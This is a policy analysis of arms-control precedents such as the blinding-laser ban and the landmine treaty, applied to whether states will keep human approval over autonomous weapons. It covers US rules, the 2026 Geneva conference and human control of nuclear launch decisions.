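In 1995 states agreed to ban laser weapons designed to blind people permanently, in a new protocol to the UN's 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Many armed forces could build such lasers, but according to Scharre and Lamberth none has put them into service.

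The ban on lasers that permanently blind people takes little military advantage away from armies, because they can still use rifles and "dazzlers", lasers that blind people for a short time. A blinded soldier can't fight, but permanent blindness adds only a little military value over those substitutes. The horror of blindness clearly mattered too, although Scharre and Lamberth find it strange that the law forbids blinding a soldier but allows killing him.

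This case fits the claim about military value but is a weak test of that claim. The nearest equivalent for autonomous weapons would be a promise that applied only where a substitute works nearly as well, such as within range of a cable-guided drone.

### Anti-personnel mines

The 1980 convention also tried to regulate landmines, for example by requiring armies to mark minefields near towns. Many armies ignored the rules, and by the mid-1990s there were more than 110 million mines in 68 countries. When the convention's members discussed mines in 1995, only 14 supported a ban, and the convention requires consensus. Canada and a coalition of campaign groups then pursued a ban outside the convention. On 3 and 4 December 1997 in Ottawa, 122 countries signed a treaty banning anti-personnel mines. By 2022 the treaty had 164 members, and states had removed or destroyed more than 53 million mines.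 The United States, Russia and China never joined.

Some of the members with the most use for mines have since left the treaty. *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (Global Rift, 2026) reports that Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland have withdrawn. Poland's withdrawal was the last to take effect, on 20 February 2026. Ukraine says it has suspended the treaty for the duration of the war, although Canada, the UN and legal experts say the treaty doesn't allow this. Finland is moving to make mines again, according to *Finland To Build A Million Landmines As Russian Threat Looms* (Newdick, 2026).

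Sweden's defence research agency, FOI, examined Finland's change of mind in *Från umbärlig till nödvändig* ("From dispensable to necessary"). The paper gives most weight to a new assessment of Russian strategy and tactics, based on the war in Ukraine. Other causes it lists include political shifts in Finland and the United States, and Finland's population and economy.

The landmine ban is the best evidence that military value decides whether a limit holds, because the treaty and the harm from mines stayed much the same while states changed their estimate of how useful mines are. Mines and explosive remnants of war killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020, so the humanitarian case for the ban was no weaker than before.

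Even so, most members stayed, including Norway, which also borders Russia. A country far from any likely invader gives up almost no military advantage by staying, so its membership is weak evidence that states will keep limits that disadvantage them. Norway's decision is stronger evidence because some of the same military arguments for leaving apply there. Stigma, domestic politics and different plans for defending the country can all keep a state in a treaty after its military disadvantages have grown.

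The five countries also had no need to cheat, because the treaty lets a member leave on six months' notice unless it is at war when the notice expires. A similar rule in a treaty on autonomous weapons would let a worried government leave openly before a war, which would warn its rivals. Secret cheating would then appeal mainly to a government that wanted surprise or was already at war and unable to leave.

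### Useful weapons that states limited anyway

States have kept some limits on weapons that clearly work. Expanding bullets, which flatten inside the body, stop a person more reliably than ordinary ones, and police forces use them for that reason. Armies have mostly kept them off the battlefield since a ban in 1899. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defences in 1972 and to ban a class of missiles in 1987, although both countries valued these weapons. The United States left the 1972 treaty in 2002, citing threats from North Korea and Iran. The 1987 treaty collapsed in 2019 after Russia violated it and both powers worried that it did not restrict China.

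Those two treaties lasted for decades partly because only two countries had to agree and each could observe much of what the other was doing. Neither condition holds for autonomous drones, which are cheap enough for dozens of armies and look the same with or without the forbidden software. Scharre and Lamberth suggest limiting something visible instead. States worried about swarms that hunt people could ban all small armed drones, however simple their software. Such a ban would be easier to check, but states would give up far more military value than they do by keeping human approval.

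These cases are not a statistical test. States rarely sign limits on weapons they consider essential, so there are few cases that show whether such limits hold. People also tend to judge a weapon's value after they know what happened. Gas may seem less useful today than it did in 1939 partly because nobody used much of it. Still, the cases suggest that a weapon's value affects compliance most when obeying the rule removes the main reason for having the weapon. When the loss is smaller, a clear rule and the fear of retaliation can be enough to make states comply.

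### Washington's rules

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security that gave the Pentagon 90 days to revise Directive 3000.09. According to the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego, the revision is meant to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and to adapt commercial and open-source AI for military use. Just Security described the update as pending in late July, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version since, although the deadline passed on 3 September. It is unclear whether the revision will keep the directive's requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment", or in what form.

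The Pentagon's 2023 directive allows fully autonomous weapons that pass a senior review, so the Pentagon could deploy them faster by shortening the review and the testing, without changing the directive's wording on human judgment. Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, asked the Pentagon how it would stop such weapons from attacking American troops. He also asked whether it had considered that an enemy might deliberately cause an accident so that the country hosting an American base would restrict use of the base.

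The Senate Armed Services Committee proposed firmer rules on 10 June, in its draft of the annual defence bill. The draft would write the directive's review process into law and try to define human judgment, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026). Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, intervene or end its attack, and take manual control. The system would have to record how it selected targets, and the Pentagon would keep a database of failures and near misses.

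Under a strict reading, the requirement that operators can intervene would rule out attacks by drones that have lost their radio link, which are the largest advantage of full autonomy outside missile defence. A looser reading might allow them if the drone stops searching automatically after a set time. The committee doesn't seem to have meant the strict reading, since it broadly endorsed lethal autonomous weapons and urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. Its draft also proposed a command for robotic systems, similar to the Autonomous Warfare Command that Hegseth announced in September.

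The House committee's version, approved on 5 June, would require the Pentagon to update its directive with many of the same issues in mind but would let it decide more of the details. Liang thought it uncertain whether Congress would pass the Senate rules. Even if it does, they would bind only the United States, and a later Congress could repeal them.

### The Geneva conference

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the UN convention that produced the laser ban. *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives a count by the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots from partway through the convention's November 2026 review conference in Geneva. The count includes states that were only open to negotiating. It is far higher than the 30 or so countries that want a complete ban, because a binding agreement could also regulate autonomous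 weapons without forbidding them all.

The conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia, blocked the mandate because all 128 members had to agree. The conference instead told a group of government experts to draft an international instrument during 2027 and 2028. States will decide afterwards whether it should be binding. The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference, Julien Thöni, defended this as a "significant step forward". The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules.

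The main positions differ in how much each state would have to give up:

- The United States prefers voluntary norms, which would let it keep rules like those in Directive 3000.09 and change them when it wants.
- Russia argues that existing humanitarian law already covers autonomous weapons and that any rules must also take account of states' defence interests. It has very probably used the V2U drone without human approval, so a ban would cost it a weapon it already has.
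- China has said since 2018 that it supports a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but it defines them very narrowly. To count, a weapon must, among other things, be impossible to stop once started and able to learn beyond what people expect. Few armies would want such a weapon, so the ban would cost China almost nothing.
- Ukraine's policy of leaving decisions to strike to people was not a legal rule as of 2025, so Ukraine could change it without leaving a treaty.
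- Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol. None of them is fighting a large war against an enemy that jams its drones.

These countries could copy the Ottawa process and write a treaty without the major powers. They have more support than the mine ban had in 1995, when 14 states backed it. But if Russia stayed out, neighbours that joined would have to give up a weapon that Russia keeps. Five of its neighbours left the mine treaty because they were in that situation.

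### Which limits states accept

The table compares the estimated cost of human approval with how governments treat limits on each use.

| Use of autonomy | What keeping human approval costs | How states treat a limit |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping missiles close to a ship or base | A lot, possibly the ship | American rules exempt it from senior review |
| Attacking vehicles under heavy jamming | Possibly most of the hits | The United States and Russia resist binding rules |
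| Attacking people | Uncertain, because mistakes are more likely | The Red Cross and campaigners want a ban, but states haven't agreed to one |
| Launching nuclear weapons | Little in most situations | The United States, China, Britain and France have endorsed human control |

The top and bottom rows fit the claim about military value well. Navies won't give up automatic missile defence, and hardly anyone asks them to. This is partly because it is useful, but also because a missile interceptor seldom endangers bystanders and doesn't look like a "killer robot".

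The row on people fits less well. Since 2021, the Red Cross has called for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and limits on other autonomous weapons. The Pentagon's review rules and ARI's proposed five-second rule are also stricter for attacks on people. Soldiers are harder to identify than tanks, so mistakes reduce the advantage of attacking them automatically. But infantry are common targets for drones in Ukraine, and the remaining advantage could be large. The stricter terms reflect moral objections at least as much as a low estimate of the weapons' military value, and the major powers have not accepted them as international law.

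The refusal of binding rules on drones could mean that American and Russian officials have concluded that full autonomy would be very valuable, but they may not know yet. Scharre and Lamberth note that states dislike giving up a new weapon before they learn what it can do, and that talk of AI as a "game-changing" technology makes them more reluctant. A government that opposes most binding limits on its forces would also refuse this one, whatever it thought of the weapon.

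Human control of nuclear weapons has the widest support among the countries with the most to lose. Britain, France and the United States committed to it in 2022. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed at a meeting in Lima on 16 November 2024 that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Russia did not join either statement.

The American and Chinese promise is not backed by inspections, and neither side could easily tell whether the other had broken it. It may not need inspections, because a long-range missile's flight normally leaves time for a person to decide, and a mistake could destroy the country that made it. In terms of the detection threshold, the gain after errors is below zero, so neither government has a reason to cheat.

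Automation might be worth more if a first strike could kill a country's leaders before they gave an order, because an automatic response would make retaliation certain. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter for that case. By most accounts, if Perimeter detected nuclear explosions and lost contact with the leadership, it passed launch authority to officers in a protected bunker rather than launching missiles entirely by itself. Soviet planners apparently wanted a person to make the final decision even then.

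There is less support for limiting AI's role in the steps before the decision to use a nuclear weapon. The Senate committee's draft would forbid AI from deciding to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but it omits a ban on using AI to choose the targets, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed eight days earlier.
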